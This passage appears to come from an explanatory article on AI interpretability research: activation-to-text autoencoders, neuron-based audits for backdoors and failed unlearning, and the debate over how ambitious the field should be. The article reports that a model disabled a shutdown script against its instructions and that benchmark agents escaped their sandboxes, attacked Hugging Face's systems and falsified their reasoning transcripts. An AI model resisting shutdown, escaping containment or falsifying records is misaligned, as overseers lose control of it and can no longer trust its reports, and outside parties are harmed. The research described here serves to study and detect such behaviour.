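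They also argue that researchers easily fool themselves without a task to check their conclusions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In a 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had run so many comparisons that some matched by chance. Several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

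DeepMind's approach doesn't require researchers to look inside a model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, but was told partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the reasoning was confused because the model couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The researchers answered their question without explaining any of the network's mechanism.

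### Anthropic's change of aim

That investigation depended on the model writing down its reasoning. Lindsey says newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and gives this as one reason for the change of aim Anthropic announced on 3 December 2026. The team now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already misbehaved outside tests. They have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. Developers need to work out why and explain it publicly, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

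The team has found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but has made more progress in translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation more accurately.

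The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variance, so at least a fifth is missing by a measure of completeness. The descriptions can also include false details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the text.

The descriptions were still useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. The researchers could check the data, so they didn't have to trust the descriptions.

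Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents with other tools, even without access to the training data that had caused it.

Checking whether a model privately suspects a test is harder because nobody can observe its beliefs, so the researchers relied on indirect evidence. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

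Anthropic's monitors use tools of this kind, which Lindsey's team considers too unreliable to be the main safeguard. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about their limits.

These tools also can't help investigators who can't run the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. According to Henry, neither published report mentions anyone reading the model's activations, and the investigators could not run the main model.

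### Neurons as safety tools

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies the same kind of practical test to neurons. Researchers can use a neuron's activation to detect a concept and its output vector to steer the model, without the extra training or labelled examples that sparse autoencoders, probes and steering methods usually need.

Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the text that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words their outputs promoted. The researchers then tried these neurons on open-weight models.

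| Task | How they used neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful text | Measured the activations of relevant neurons | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steer a model | Used the neurons' output vectors | About as good as trained methods |
| Find behaviours added by finetuning | Compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |
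| Check whether unlearning worked | Traced how each type of unlearning lowered test scores | Most methods seemed to hide knowledge rather than remove it |

If developers already have good labelled examples of a harm, they should usually train a classifier. Neurons could be more useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples.

Some of the finetuned models had backdoors, and in others narrow training had caused broader misbehaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reused functions the neurons already had. An auditor can therefore start from descriptions of the original model's neurons and look for changes.

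These planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text. The auditor could also compare each model with a version from before the finetuning. A developer looking for a behaviour that arose during the original training would have no clean version for comparison.

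The unlearning result also shows that performance on a task can be misleading. The researchers studied models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models scored lower on questions about it, but much of the knowledge still seemed to be there, and some of the unlearning methods appeared to work like a backdoor. A developer who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models were safe to release.

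### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who helped develop the sparse transformers with small circuits, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao gives a personal opinion, not OpenAI's position.

Gao first argues that knowing a mechanism can help us distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values at a time learns little from each printout and may settle on the wrong explanation. With a debugger, the programmer can see what the program is doing and can find several wrong assumptions at once. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a similar view of the model might show whether it was trying to pass the test or had simply been reminded of its principles.

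The second argument starts from Gao's expectation that future models will look very different from current ones. Developers have a better chance of knowing which changes would break a safety method if they know why it works, and not only that it has worked so far. Otherwise, it may fail without warning.

Gao accepts that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but doesn't think this holds the field back. Every current method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so progress means getting good results on increasingly strict measures. But a stricter measure makes the same work look less impressive, which discourages researchers from using one, so Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

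To illustrate progress, Gao compares GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the right name with circuits in the sparse transformers. The older circuit's attention heads contain 1,664 channels in total. Some of the newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly stricter ablation test. But the researchers trained the newer models to be easier to interpret, so the comparison is not like for like. Gao hopes the field can eventually produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, and that lessons from it would help with GPT-2.

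One commenter replied that no person could hold all of a model's details in mind, and that being certain of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter saw little reason to call the work "ambitious" instead of "pragmatic" if researchers settled for answers that were merely more reliable. Another commenter thought that researchers should judge ambitious projects by what they might achieve with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

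The two camps disagree more about how to divide the field's time than about methods. Nanda and colleagues do not think ambitious work should stop, and would welcome a complicated method that was shown to work. They also count making correct predictions from an explanation as a suitable task, as Gao's colleagues did when they used a circuit to predict which lists would cause errors. A critic of their approach argued that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries around their eventual uses. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

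### Behaviours that nobody thought to test

If an audit finds most of the behaviours that researchers plant, it can probably find other behaviours like them. How much this result is evidence about real dangers depends on how similar those dangers are to the planted behaviours.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. An audit method finds 80% of planted behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing in this model, and real dangers are as easy to find as planted ones, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the method finds only 20% of real dangers, the chance is still about 8%. The developer can't tell from the planted behaviours alone which figure is right.

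Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test where every lie comes with such an admission and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. They recommend trying methods on different kinds of data and replacing a task once it stops tracking the real goal.

A method may also stop working when someone tries to defeat it. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who stopped a probe from catching any harmful cases, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Nanda answers that interpretability can still be one layer of defence, provided it catches some problems that the other layers miss.

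Tools that suggest unexpected hypotheses offer some protection against dangers nobody has listed, but researchers usually need a reason to look. With the Russian answers, for example, they had already noticed something was wrong, but a backdoor that has never been triggered would give them no clue.
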